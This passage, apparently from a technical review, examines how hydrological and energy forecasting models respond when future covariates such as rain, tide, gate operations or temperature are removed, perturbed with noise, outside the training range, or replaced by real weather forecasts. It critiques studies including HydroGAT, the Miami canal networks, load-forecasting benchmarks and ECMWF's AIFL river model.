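Sarkar and colleagues also tested the trained model, without retraining it, by adding random errors to its future rain, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 0.8. Forecasts for both basins tolerated errors up to 0.3. Beyond 0.4, the Cedar forecasts collapsed, even though they had not needed future rain, while the Des Moines forecasts held up better. The researchers conclude that missing information damages forecasts less than wrong information does.

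HydroGAT gives no units for the noise, which makes the result hard to interpret. The model takes the logarithm of the rain (after adding 1) and rescales it so that 0 is a dry hour and 1 is the wettest hour in the data. If the noise was added on this scale and the wettest hour had 100 millimetres, an error of +0.4 would turn a dry hour into one with about 5 millimetres of rain, and an error of +0.8 would turn it into one with almost 40. With a standard deviation of 0.4, about one hour in six would gain more than 5 millimetres, and many of those hours far more, so the noise would add well over 200 millimetres of false rain over the three days. If the noise was in millimetres, an error of 0.4 would be a light drizzle. The rescaled units seem more likely, since a drizzle should not make a forecast collapse. In that case, the forecast collapsed under errors far worse than those of a normal weather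 forecast.

Sarkar and colleagues explain the Cedar result by arguing that a slow river accumulates rain errors over time, whereas a fast one does not. This is hard to reconcile with their account of the removal test. If rain takes several days to reach the Cedar gauges, an error in tomorrow's rain should hardly affect the flow over the next 72 hours. In a linear model the two tests would also have to agree, because a covariate that adds nothing gets a weight near zero and errors in it can do little harm.

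A more likely explanation is that the Cedar network learned to react to future rain more strongly than the river does. Training on true rain does little to prevent this as long as the reactions cancel out or stay small on real storms. Random noise in every hour does not resemble any real storm, and a neural network can respond in almost any way to inputs unlike those in its training data.

*C-STRIDE* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for a network that forecasts maps of flood depth across a river basin for 24 hours, using stream gauges and the observed future rain. The errors that the researchers added to the rain hurt the forecasts far less than leaving the rain out did. Rain improved the forecasts at the gauges at long lead times but not at the first hourly step. The two studies used different noise on different scales, so together they show only that whether wrong rain is worse than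 missing rain depends on how wrong it is. The same is true for linear models under Ashley's criterion.

### The canals of Miami

The best-known large effect of future covariates on water-level forecasts comes from Miami, where the canals and rivers are tidal and managers control them with gates and pumps. Shi, Stebliankin and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Transformer Network for Flood Forecasting with Heterogeneous Covariates*, predicted hourly water levels at four points for the next 24 hours. They ran seven neural networks with and without the future covariates (rain, tide, and gate and pump settings). The table gives the mean absolute error in feet for five of the networks.

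| Network | With future covariates | Without |
|---|---|---|
| FloodGTN (parallel version) | 0.055 | 0.127 |
| Transformer | 0.068 | 0.132 |
| Graph network | 0.075 | 0.138 |
| Recurrent network | 0.087 | 0.167 |
| Convolutional network | 0.105 | 0.203 |

The errors roughly doubled without the future covariates. For FloodGTN, the researchers' own model, the error rose from 1.7 to 3.9 centimetres. The networks ranked in the same order, and the choice of inputs affected the error more than the choice of network.

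The researchers removed all the future covariates together, so this result cannot isolate the effect of rain or bound the value of a rain forecast. Only the rain requires a weather forecast. Astronomers can calculate the tide years ahead, and operators know which gates they plan to open, at least for the next few hours.

In a companion study of the Miami River, *Deep Learning Models for Water Stage Predictions in South Florida* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2023), the "tide" input is the water level measured at a gauge at the river's downstream end. The study area covers only the last 5.6 miles of the river, so this gauge is close to the places where the network predicts the level. Its readings include storm surge, which tide tables do not.

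The gate and pump inputs are measured flows, not planned settings. The flow through an open gate depends on the water level on each side of it, and three of the four targets are the levels just downstream of the gates. The future flow therefore contains some information about the level the network has to predict. It also reflects decisions that operators made once a storm had arrived. An operator forecasting today knows the planned gate opening but not tomorrow's flow, so they would get a smaller benefit than these experiments suggest.

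The companion study has no removal test, but in its noise test, adding 20% random noise changed the errors of all five networks by less than 4%, and those of four by about 0.1% or less. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks are robust. According to the heading of their results table, they added the noise only to the rain, although in the text they refer to the covariates in general. If the noise was proportional to the rain, it never put rain into a dry hour or moved a storm to another day, which are the errors that matter most in real forecasts. A change of 0.1% may also mean that the networks barely used the rain.

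With 40% noise, the errors "roughly doubled", but the researchers do not show these results. A doubling is hard to reconcile with the 4% increase at 20% noise. If the noise is independent, doubling it quadruples the added variance and should raise the error by about 15% in total. Perhaps the researchers applied the 40% noise to the tide and the flows as well.

### The same canals with the tide left in

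*Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating these inputs. In a compound flood, several causes, such as heavy rain and a high sea level, act together. The study forecasts hourly water levels across the Miami-Dade canals 48 hours ahead and always gives the models the astronomical tide.

Zheng and colleagues tested four model structures. The first is a graph network that treats each gauge and input series as a node. The second is a hybrid that combines attention and a graph network with a simple physical calculation. The other two compute a water balance step by step, one with a small neural correction and one without.

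Each model was trained twice, once with the recorded future rain, storm surge and gate and pump operations, and once without them. For the graph network, the median NSE in 2019 was 0.85 with these inputs and 0.81 without. The inputs lowered its mean absolute error by only 5%, from 2.53 to 2.41 centimetres. They made no difference in the first six hours of the forecast, but between 25 and 48 hours they lowered the error from 3.19 to 2.99 centimetres. The hybrid improved by about as much as the graph network, and the plain water balance by only about 0.01 in NSE.

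Different gauges explain part of the large contrast with the doubling in the 2023 study, since many of Zheng and colleagues' gauges lie well inland. But the tide is probably the main reason. The 2023 study removed the tide as an input along with the rain, and the tide raises and lowers the water level near the sea twice a day. When the tide is kept as an input, perfect knowledge of rain, surge and operations together adds little at a typical canal gauge over two days.

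In some models, the true future inputs improved groundwater forecasts more than canal forecasts. At the study's 35 wells, they raised the median NSE of the hybrid from 0.90 to 0.93 and of the corrected water balance from 0.85 to 0.91. Rain soaks quickly into the porous limestone under Miami, so these wells respond much faster than the aquifers in the French study.

### A drainage network without its future rain

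Future rain mattered far more in Zheng and colleagues' other test system, a simulated storm drain network on the coast. The network drains only 1.3 square kilometres, so rain reaches the pipes within minutes. Zheng and colleagues generated 900 artificial storms, simulated the water depths with SWMM, and trained the same four model structures to forecast depths six hours ahead in 15-minute steps.

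The table gives the models' NSE and critical success index (CSI) with the true future rain and with none. The CSI is the number of correctly forecast threshold crossings divided by that number plus misses and false alarms. The threshold at each point is the depth that the water exceeded 5% of the time in the training data.

| Model | NSE, true rain | NSE, no future rain | CSI, true rain | CSI, no future rain |
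|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Hybrid | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Water balance with neural correction | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Water balance alone | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Last depth repeated | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Without future rainfall data, all four structures lost about half or more of their NSE. They still beat a forecast that repeats the last measured depth, but that forecast detected threshold crossings better than any of them did.

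Zheng and colleagues removed the future rain in the harsher way, by setting it to zero in models trained on true rain instead of retraining them without it. In the middle of a storm, the zero input means that the rain has just stopped, so the model predicts that the pipes will drain. It would then miss many hours of high water that a forecast repeating the last measured depth gets right, which probably explains why that simple forecast had a better CSI.

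Retraining would have narrowed the gap, perhaps by a lot, because every main storm in the data has the same 12-hour pattern and differs only in size and starting time. A model without future rain could learn to recognize the start of the pattern and estimate the rest. Real storms are less predictable. The test data also consist entirely of storms, so the gap over an ordinary year would be smaller.

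The researchers also held the sea level surge at its last value when they removed the rain. This is unlikely to have mattered, because in a separate experiment a higher sea level left the median forecast near the outlet unchanged in all four structures.

None of the river and canal studies that used the true future rain scored a forecast distribution, so they provide no direct evidence on calibration. The drainage results indicate how large the calibration error could be. The graph network's root mean squared error was 6.9 centimetres with true rain and 16.5 centimetres without it. If its errors were Gaussian, a 90% interval based on the first figure would extend 11.4 centimetres each way and cover only about 51% of the outcomes without future rain. With a real rain forecast, coverage would fall somewhere between 51% and 90%, but a removal test cannot show where.

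### From true rain to different rain

For the real canals and rivers, Zheng and colleagues also ran the models with rain forecasts they could have made at the time. Instead of a weather model, they used a linear regression to estimate the total rain of the next 48 hours from past rain, water levels and the season, then spread this total evenly over the period. In Miami-Dade, this forecast explained about 11% of the variation in rain at a typical gauge. Setting the forecast to zero made practically no difference, as the graph network's median NSE fell from 0.811 to 0.804 and the hybrid's rose from 0.804 to 0.811.

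In Houston, the rain forecast had no skill. Models trained on true rain and then run on this forecast had an NSE 0.09 to 0.18 lower than the same structures trained without future inputs. Theory predicts such a loss for this approach, known as perfect prog, when the weather forecast is poor. On the Aire and Calder rivers in England, the rain forecast explained about 12% of the variation, and three of the four structures had an NSE about 0.01 higher than their counterparts without future inputs. Zheng and colleagues attribute about four fifths of the graph network's advantage over repeating the last measured level on these rivers to the rain forecast.

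A model that scores well with the true rain may still respond incorrectly when the rain changes. Zheng and colleagues tested this on the simulated drainage network by rerunning the same storm with 25.4 millimetres of extra rain and comparing the simulated change in peak depth with the change in each forecast. With the true rain, the graph network and the hybrid were almost equally accurate, with NSE differing by 0.01. With the extra rain, the graph network's predicted peak fell in about a fifth of the cases in which the simulated peak rose, ten times as often as the hybrid's. Real rain forecasts always differ from the rain that falls, so the graph network's forecasts would depend in practice on a response to rain that it had learned badly.

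## Experiments that put errors or unseen values into future covariates

To find how accurate a weather forecast has to be before it is worth using, researchers add errors of known size to the true values and look for the size at which the model would do better with no future weather. Removing the future weather altogether cannot show this. Electricity demand suits this test because it responds to temperature within hours.

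Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, ran such a test on day-ahead forecasts of hourly demand. They used three North American datasets of five years each and tested on the last year. In California (2021–2025), the covariates are temperatures in five regions and the output of solar and wind farms. In New England (2015–2019), they are temperature, dew point and the grid operator's own day-ahead estimate of demand. The third dataset, from an unnamed utility (1987–1991), includes only temperature.

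Three of the study's eight models can use future covariates. The study tested Chronos-2 zero-shot, with its pretrained weights unchanged, and again after fine-tuning, which is brief further training on each dataset. It trained TimesNet and Informer from scratch on each dataset. TimesNet finds the strongest cycles in the recent data, such as the daily one, and analyzes how the series changes within and between them.

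### The scale of the noise

To set the size of the errors, Kaljevic and colleagues fitted an ARIMA model to each covariate's training data and measured the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of its errors over a six-month validation period. At forecast time, they replaced each future value with

$$\tilde x_{i,t}=x_{i,t}+\lambda\,\sigma_i\,z_{i,t},$$

where $z_{i,t}$ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution for every covariate and hour. If $\sigma_i$ is 1.5 degrees for a temperature series, $\lambda=0.5$ gives each hour an error with a standard deviation of 0.75 degrees. The covariates before the forecast origin stay exact.

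The researchers don't specify how far ahead the ARIMA model forecast. If it forecast one hour ahead, $\sigma_i$ is small, because temperature changes little from one hour to the next, and $\lambda=1$ may produce smaller errors than a real day-ahead weather forecast. If it forecast the whole six months in one run, $\sigma_i$ is close to the natural variation of the temperature, and a forecast with $\lambda=1$ would barely pass Ashley's test. We therefore can't tell which value of $\lambda$ corresponds to a real weather forecast.

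### Break-even points

The table gives the mean absolute error for California in megawatts.

| Model | No future covariates | Exact | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, zero-shot | 604 | 550 | 618 | 733 | 1,267 |
| Chronos-2, fine-tuned | 567 | 479 | 523 | 590 | 866 |
| TimesNet | 698 | 549 | 555 | 572 | 846 |
| Informer | 897 | 669 | 704 | 792 | 1,703 |

With exact covariates, zero-shot Chronos-2 improved by 9%, fine-tuned Chronos-2 by 16% and TimesNet by 21%. At $\lambda=0.5$, the zero-shot version was worse than without future covariates. The fine-tuned version reached that point between 0.5 and 1, and TimesNet between 1 and 5. Linear interpolation gives the following break-even values of $\lambda$. Those above 1 are rough, because the researchers tested no values between 1 and 5.

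| Model | California | New England | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, zero-shot | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Chronos-2, fine-tuned | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| TimesNet | 2.8 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

Kaljevic and colleagues conclude that TimesNet is more robust than Chronos-2 when covariates are very noisy. But a break-even point compares a model only with itself, and TimesNet's is high partly because the model forecasts poorly without future covariates. In California at $\lambda=1$, fine-tuned Chronos-2 without future covariates has the lowest error (567), just ahead of TimesNet with the noisy ones (572). On the other two datasets at $\lambda=1$, TimesNet with noisy covariates has the lowest error. At $\lambda=5$, every model on every dataset would have done better without future covariates.

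The models trained on exact covariates and received noisy ones only at forecast time, which is the perfect prog approach. Retraining them on noisy covariates, the neural equivalent of re-estimating the slope, would probably have raised every break-even point.

### Hourly noise and real weather errors

Kaljevic and colleagues added no noise to the New England operator's demand estimate because it is already a forecast of the load and so contains real errors. The New England models therefore had noisy weather inputs but an intact forecast of the quantity they had to predict. Exact future covariates cut the error of zero-shot Chronos-2 by 46% there, compared with 9% in California, and the demand estimate is the likely reason for the difference. They do not report the error of that estimate on its own, so it is unclear how much any of the models improved on it.

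At $\lambda=5$, zero-shot Chronos-2 had an error of 1,208 in New England, more than twice its error without future covariates, even though its demand estimate was intact. A model that had stopped using the temperatures would probably have kept most of the gain.

Another weakness is that the noise is unbiased and independent from hour to hour, whereas real weather errors can persist and lean in one direction, as Kaljevic and colleagues acknowledge. HydroGAT's noise test had the same problem. As with rainfall, persistent errors add up. If hourly errors have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the 24-hour average temperature is typically off by about 1.4 degrees when each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous one, but by only about 0.4 degrees when the errors are independent.

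Buildings warm up over many hours, so demand depends more on the average temperature over those hours than on the temperature in any single hour. A network that smooths its inputs can remove most of the independent noise, but it can't correct a forecast that is too warm all day. Kaljevic and colleagues suggest that TimesNet is robust because its cycles are less sensitive to random disturbances than the raw values are. If so, its advantage could shrink or vanish with real weather errors. Independent noise can also exaggerate the damage, because it produces jagged temperatures unlike real weather. In the California data, it also gives solar farms some output at midnight, unless the researchers corrected for this without mentioning it.

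More realistic errors are possible without an archive of past forecasts for every site. In *Robustness of Deep Learning Models for PV Power Forecasting*, Chen, Zhao and Chen (2026) compared past forecasts from HRRR, a US weather model, with measurements to design errors for sunlight and temperature. Their sunlight errors persist from hour to hour, grow when the sky is cloudy and can include a bias. They also recalculate direct and diffuse sunlight from the altered total to keep the three values consistent. Under medium and strong errors, neural networks that process whole sequences held up better than LightGBM, a method based on decision trees. The models predicted the output of simulated solar panels, which excludes the faults and shutdowns of real plants.

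The load study scores only point forecasts. *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect on intervals in three real-world tasks. Foundation models forecast the covariates, then used their own median forecasts as if these were known future values. This gave a higher quantile loss than forecasting all the series together, and the intervals covered fewer outcomes. Passing on the uncertainty of the covariate forecasts reversed much, but not all, of this deterioration. Theory predicts the same benefit from pooling many weather scenarios.

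### Hiding covariates during training

*Exogenous Dropout* tests a remedy that takes one line of code. At each training step, the researchers set each covariate's entire past and future to zero with probability $p=0.3$ and divide the remaining covariates by $1-p$ to keep expected values unchanged. At forecast time, the network receives all the covariates.

The linear example from the theory section gives one reason why this helps. The rescaled covariate has the variance $V/(1-p)$, but its covariance with the target is still $bV$, so the model learns the slope $(1-p)b$ instead of $b$. The error variance of the target is then

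$$\sigma^2+b^2\left[p^2V+(1-p)^2m\right].$$

With $V=100$, $b=0.5$ and $\sigma^2=9$, the slope learned with dropout is 0.35. For the fair weather forecast ($m=40$), dropout reduces the error variance from 19 to 16.2, almost as low as with a re-estimated slope (16.1). For the poor forecast ($m=150$), it reduces the error variance from 46.5 to 29.6, which is better than leaving the covariate out (34) but worse than re-estimating the slope (24). With the true weather, the error variance rises from 9 to 11.3. Dropout shrinks the slope by the same share however good the forecast is, so the model loses some accuracy when the inputs are correct.

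The experiments cover electricity prices in five markets, the water level of the Rapel reservoir in Chile, and weather measurements from Jena in Germany. The researchers damaged the test covariates in three ways: adding noise as large as the covariate's variation, shifting them 3 to 24 steps in time, and removing them all. The table gives the results for DAG, the network that did best with dropout. Each figure is DAG's mean squared error minus that of PatchTST without covariates, so negative values mean DAG had the lower error.

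| Data and dropout rate | Clean | Noise | Shifted | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, no dropout | −28% | +32% | +25% | +24% |
| Prices, 0.3 | −26% | +3% | −8% | −4% |
| Prices, 0.7 | −22% | −6% | −14% | −10% |
| Jena, no dropout | −44% | −10% | −19% | −15% |
| Jena, 0.3 | −39% | −12% | −13% | −15% |
| Jena, 0.7 | −31% | −8% | −5% | −14% |

For prices, a dropout rate of 0.3 removed most of the damage and raised the error on clean covariates by only about 2%. The researchers call the increase in clean error negligible, but for Jena the same rate raised it by 8%, and a rate of 0.7 raised it by 22%. Dropout also made the Jena forecasts worse when the covariates were shifted in time, where DAG was already robust and had little to gain. For the reservoir, a rate of 0.3 slightly improved DAG's forecasts even on clean inputs.

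PatchTST is a different network, so a negative figure in the comparison with it doesn't prove that the covariates helped. For the reservoir, DAG without dropout was 8% better than PatchTST even with all of DAG's covariates missing. The tests are also harsher than most real use, because the errors affect past covariates too, which a forecaster would normally have measured.

The researchers also built BoundEx, a network with a learned gate that can reduce the influence of the covariates. They expected the gate to close when the covariates were bad, but for prices, its average value fell only from 0.73 to 0.60 when all the covariates were missing. DAG with dropout was more accurate than BoundEx with dropout in all three domains, on both clean and damaged inputs.

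### Retraining on noisy inputs

Another remedy is to train on covariates as inaccurate as those the model will receive when forecasting. In *SLiDE*, Pütz, Glavas and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to the future covariates, with half the standard deviation of each covariate, and retrained every network on the noisy covariates. The SLiDE model compresses the past into a hidden state, then updates that state at each time step by applying the same linear transformation and adding the effect of that step's covariates.

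On the five electricity markets, the noise raised SLiDE's mean absolute error by 2–5% and TimeXer's by 1–4%. In Germany, SLiDE's error rose from 0.265 to 0.278 and TimeXer's from 0.278 to 0.290, in units of the price's standard deviation. The inputs were day-ahead forecasts of demand and generation, so they already contained real forecast errors before the noise was added.

Error increased much more for a simulated vibrating system whose covariate is the force on it. SLiDE's error almost tripled, from 0.085 to 0.243. KoopSubnet, a network designed for modelling physical systems, had a lower error than SLiDE on the clean data (0.064) but a slightly higher one on the noisy data (0.250). The simulation has no other source of randomness, so errors in the force account for nearly all of the increase.

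Pütz and colleagues measured how well networks forecast after training on noisy inputs, but not how much the retraining helped, because they did not test how a network trained on clean inputs forecasts from noisy ones. The linear formulas suggest that retraining helps only a little at this noise level. With $m=0.25V$, a model that uses the true slope keeps 75% of the covariate's benefit, and one that uses a re-estimated slope keeps 80%. The researchers also did not test the retrained networks on clean inputs. In the linear case, the retrained model would lose 4% of the benefit on clean inputs because its slope would be a fifth too small.

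### Beyond the range of the training data

A correct covariate can also increase forecast error if its value did not occur in the training data. In the German price data, 93 of the 437 test days had at least one future covariate outside the training range. On those days, SLiDE's mean squared error was 0.278 and TimeXer's was 0.384, compared with 0.156 and 0.166 on the other days. Replacing SLiDE's encoder of past data with an ordinary dense network raised its error on the 93 days to 0.342. Pütz and colleagues attribute the difference to SLiDE's simpler structure, which makes it less likely to learn patterns that hold only in the training data.

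*CovNovBench* (Pan, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) tested how six foundation models handle unseen covariate values zero-shot. Its 88,476 series come from four sources and cover tumor growth, intensive care and river flow. It counts a numerical covariate as novel if its future values leave the range in that series' own history, as rainfall would when a record storm hits a river or a well.

The river data come from 666 gauges in eastern Germany. The target is the flow at a downstream gauge over the next five days, in six-hour steps, and the main covariate is the flow at one or two upstream gauges. If the upstream flow stayed between 10 and 30 cubic metres per second during the 25-day history, a peak of 32 to 50 counts as moderately outside the range and a peak of 50 or more as extremely outside. The table gives the RMSSE for four of the models.

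| Model | Within or near the range | Moderately outside | Extremely outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.06 | 1.90 | 5.41 |
| TabPFN-TS | 1.19 | 2.17 | 7.85 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.44 | 3.05 | 9.44 |
| Moirai-1.1 | 1.53 | 3.07 | 9.56 |

Across the whole benchmark, error was higher with novel covariates in 52 of 54 comparisons. Much of the increase for rivers may come from the error metric, RMSSE, rather than from how the models use the covariate. The RMSSE's denominator is small if the previous 25 days were calm, so a flood raises the score even if the relative error stays the same. Pan and colleagues did not run the models without the upstream flow, so their results cannot show whether the covariate helped during floods.

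Chronos-2 forecast the right direction of change 53% of the time within the range and 60% of the time far outside it. It apparently predicted that the flow would change but got the size of the change wrong.

The short history also makes more floods count as novel. At six-hour steps, Chronos-2 can take in more than five years of history. That would include many earlier floods, which a hydrologist forecasting a real river would use.

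### Responses with a known answer

*WhatIf-Bench* avoids the missing-comparison problem by setting the response to the covariates by hand, so the correct answer is known for any covariate value. Its 100 target series come from simulators of data centers, power grids, road traffic and water networks. The researchers first tried to change the covariates inside the simulators, but some runs failed and others switched the system into a state that nobody could have predicted from its history. They therefore kept the simulated series and added each covariate's effect with a fixed formula.

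Each history contains 1 to 64 events, periods in which one to five covariates move away from their normal values and the target responds. The model then forecasts one more event, given the future covariates. In a Replay task, this event repeats the covariate values of an earlier one. In a Novel task, the values lie outside those in the history. The score is the percentage by which the model's error is lower than the error from repeating the last observed value. This reference error grows when the target moves further, unlike the one in the RMSSE.

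| Model | Replay | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 43% |
| TS-ICL | 80% | 24% |
| XGBoost | 65% | 7% |
| Linear regression | 49% | −7% |

Claude and Gemini are general language models that received the series as text, and TS-ICL is a time-series foundation model. XGBoost collapses because decision trees cannot extrapolate. If the largest storm in the history had 40 millimetres of rain, a tree model forecasts the same response to 80 millimetres as to 40. Linear regression can extrapolate, but many of the benchmark's responses are curved, and the simple version used here includes only the covariates of the same time step, not the target's recent level.

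Claude's score on Novel tasks fell from 75% when one covariate changed to 19% when five changed at once, while the number of covariates made little difference in Replay tasks. Some of these Novel tasks may have no certain answer, because one or two past events cannot separate the effects of five covariates that always move together. The researchers included them because such cases occur in practice. When the number of past events rose from one to 64, Claude's score on Novel tasks rose from 24% to 58%, and that of Chronos-2 rose from 6% to 35%. The language models took several minutes per series, while most of the foundation models took less than half a second.

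In these tasks, the target responds for as long as an event lasts, so they don't test the delayed responses of rivers and aquifers. Choi and colleagues tested delayed responses with artificial series in which a pulse in the covariate produces a pulse in the target some steps later. Each history contained nine examples of the same pattern. Without a delay, Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 forecast a response of the right kind but too weak. TimesFM-3's response dropped sharply at short delays, and Chronos-2's at longer ones. When the delay was so long that the covariate pulse came before the forecast origin, as when rain has fallen but not yet reached a well, both models barely responded. A simple regression fitted to the same history still forecast a substantial response at every delay, so the history contained enough information to predict one.

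## Tests with real weather forecasts as inputs

Researchers can run a model on the forecasts that a weather service issued at the time, instead of adding artificial errors to the weather inputs. These forecasts contain the errors an operator would have faced, including the biases and persistent mistakes that random noise leaves out. However, most networks learn from a different kind of weather data than they receive in use.

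### Training weather and operational weather

A reanalysis is convenient for training because it covers decades with one fixed weather model. Weather services compute their forecasts with a newer model, often on a finer grid, so a forecast can differ from the reanalysis even for the same day. In *AIFL*, Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026) compared daily rain in ERA5-Land, a version of ERA5 for the land surface, with one-day-ahead forecasts from the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), ECMWF's physical weather model. The comparison covered 2,003 river basins from 2016 to 2019.

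For each basin, they kept the days with more than 1 millimetre of rain and computed the Wasserstein distance between the two records, which is the average amount by which the values in one record have to shift to match the distribution of the other. In the median basin, this distance was 4.5% of mean wet-day rain. It exceeded 11.9% in a tenth of the basins and reached 63.8% in the worst one. If an average wet day brings 8 millimetres, these distances are about 0.4, 1 and 5 millimetres. The two records agreed best in Europe and North America and differed most in Africa and South America.

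The distance doesn't depend on the dates of the rainfall. If the reanalysis has 5 millimetres on Monday and 20 on Tuesday, and the forecasts have the reverse, the distance is zero, but a river forecast based on them would peak a day early. The distance therefore detects a bias in the amounts, which a network can learn to correct, but not errors in timing, which a network can't learn to correct.

The ERA5 reanalysis also runs about five days behind the present, so an operator forecasting today has no reanalysis of the latest storms. This delay matters little for a well that takes three weeks to respond to rain, but a river may already be rising from yesterday's rain. The network in *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* receives each source with a realistic delay: two days for a European grid of weather station data, one day for a global grid of rain gauge data, and about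 four hours for satellite estimates of rain. AIFL, like the river network of Ozer and colleagues, avoids the delay by using one-day-ahead forecasts in place of measured weather for every past day.

Training on forecasts from the start would remove the mismatch, but the archives are short and uneven. The high-resolution IFS forecasts had a grid spacing of 25 kilometres until January 2010, 16 kilometres until March 2016 and 9 kilometres since then. A network trained on the whole archive learns partly from the errors of retired weather models. ECMWF now also has a neural weather model, AIFS, which according to Taccari and colleagues competes with physical models in accuracy several days ahead. Its errors will differ from those of the IFS, so a river model tuned to one may need retuning for the other.

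### A river model trained on reanalysis and then on forecasts

AIFL is a global river model that ECMWF researchers designed for real-time use. It is an LSTM with 1,024 hidden units that takes 180 days of five weather variables (rain, temperature, air pressure and two kinds of radiation) and 203 fixed attributes of the basin. It predicts a single river flow value, without quantiles, for each of the last ten of those days. AIFL receives no measured river flow, so any error in the past weather inputs also distorts its estimate of how much water the basin holds.

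Taccari and colleagues first pretrained it on ERA5-Land weather and measured flows from 1980 to 2019 in 18,588 basins, after removing duplicate and implausible records from a set of 22,371 gauges. They then fine-tuned all the weights on one-day-ahead IFS forecasts from 2016 to 2019, in the 2,010 basins with complete flow records for those years. The design resembles the two regressions of Marzban and colleagues in using a long reanalysis record to learn the river's response and a short forecast archive to learn the correction.

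The researchers compared this with two simpler ways of training. The test period for the finished model runs from January 2021 to September 2024.

| Training | Median KGE |
|---|---|
| Reanalysis, then forecasts | 0.663 |
| Forecasts only | 0.645 |
| Random mix of the two in one stage | 0.604 |

The two-stage model beat the forecasts-only model in 56% of the basins and the mixed model in 64%. Its margin over the forecasts-only model is small, even though that model trained on only four years of forecasts. When the researchers repeated both stages from three random starting points, the median KGE ranged from 0.660 to 0.674, and they report no such repeats for the two alternatives. Pretraining brings in up to about 90 times as many basin-years, so the two-stage model's advantage may come from seeing more rivers and floods and have little to do with the order of the data. The mixed model may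 have done worst because it had to learn a single response to two kinds of rain, presumably without any input that told them apart.

### Which basins gained from fine-tuning

A forecaster with no archive of past forecasts cannot fine-tune a pretrained model on them. Taccari and colleagues tested how much this matters by running AIFL on IFS forecasts before and after fine-tuning. The pretrained model had never received a forecast in training. Fine-tuning raised the mean KGE from 0.21 to 0.44, but KGE rose in only 44.7% of the basins, and the median change was −0.013.

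The rise in the mean comes from a minority of basins that the pretrained model had forecast very badly. KGE rose by more than 0.1 in 17.7% of basins, and the average gain among the significantly improved basins was 1.75. Gains this large are possible because KGE has no lower limit. If forecasts average three times the observed flow, KGE is at best −1, and correcting the volume can raise it to 0.75. On the Hokitika River in New Zealand, for example, IFS rain was too heavy during storms, and the pretrained model overestimated the flow between floods throughout 2022. After fine-tuning, the forecasts were close to the measured flow.

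KGE fell mostly in basins that the pretrained model already forecast well, and it fell by more than 0.1 in 22.7% of basins. The researchers describe the losses as minor, but their averages suggest otherwise. A gain of 1.75 in 17.7% of basins would raise the overall mean by 0.31. The mean rose by only 0.23, so the remaining basins must have lost an average of about 0.1, more than five times the margin between two-stage and forecasts-only training.

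These results suggest that switching from reanalysis to one-day forecasts does no harm in a typical basin but badly degrades predictions in some. An operator could choose between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights for each river by comparing their errors in a validation year. Taccari and colleagues mention selective fine-tuning as future work.

### Ten days ahead with one-day rain

The test with a median KGE of 0.66 used one-day-ahead weather forecasts for all 180 days, including the ten days being forecast. For day 10, the model used a rain forecast that ECMWF issued nine days after the forecast origin, so nobody could have issued this prediction ten days ahead. The model therefore had close to perfect foresight of the weather, apart from the errors of a one-day forecast.

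When the same model was given weather forecasts with longer lead times, its median KGE fell steadily, from 0.663 with one-day forecasts to 0.215 with ten-day forecasts, and its median NSE was negative beyond day 5. Nearly all the loss was in the correlation, while the bias and spread of the flows hardly changed, so with ten-day forecasts the model still produced about the right amount of water but on the wrong days.

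This test probably errs in the opposite direction. Taccari and colleagues say that only the weather input changed between runs, which implies that all 180 days of weather input in the last run came from ten-day forecasts. An operator would have one-day forecasts for past days and would need longer ones only for days after the forecast origin.

Suppose a river's flow depends equally on the last 20 days of rain, and the error variance of a rain forecast is 10 one day ahead and grows by 10 per day, with independent errors. An operator's forecast for day 10 uses ten future days of rain, with error variances from 10 to 100, and ten past days with 10 each, so the total error variance is 650. If all 20 days come from ten-day forecasts, as in the test, the total is 2,000. For a stream that depends only on the same day's rain, the total is 100 either way. The test would therefore exaggerate the operational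 loss most for slow rivers, and most of the test basins are larger ones. AIFL's median KGE on day 10 in operation should lie between 0.215 and 0.663, perhaps well above the lower figure.

A forecast with a negative NSE can still be useful. If a forecast has the same mean and spread as the observed flow, its NSE is $2r-1$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two, so it is negative whenever $r$ is below 0.5. Ashley's criterion sets the same threshold for a single run of a weather model. With $r=0.4$, the NSE is −0.2, and multiplying the forecast's departures from the mean by 0.4 would raise it to $0.4^2=0.16$. AIFL can't make this adjustment because it was trained only on one-day forecasts, so it gives ten-day rain forecasts the same weight. Training on forecasts with matching lead times would allow the adjustment, but the researchers leave this for future work.

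One example shows real ten-day forecasts for a flood on a small river at Straimont, Belgium, during Storm Henk. The flow peaked at about 57 cubic metres per second on 3 January 2024. The forecast issued on 27 December missed the flood because that day's rain forecast had little rain at first and peaked too late. From six days before the peak, the forecasts consistently predicted a flood, at first of about 50 cubic metres per second. The forecast made one day before the peak was 55.5. The last few forecasts were too high for 4 January, at about 70 when the actual flow was 53. One storm can't establish a typical lead time, but this one shows that rain forecasts can become useful suddenly.

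AIFL misses most large floods. With flood thresholds fitted separately to the simulated and measured flows, it detected 39% of the floods that occur on average every 1.5 years, 14% of five-year floods and none of the ten-year or rarer floods. (The paper's conclusion gives a detection rate of one third for 50-year floods, but the results table gives zero.) The researchers attribute the misses to training on squared error, which tends to make a network underestimate peaks.

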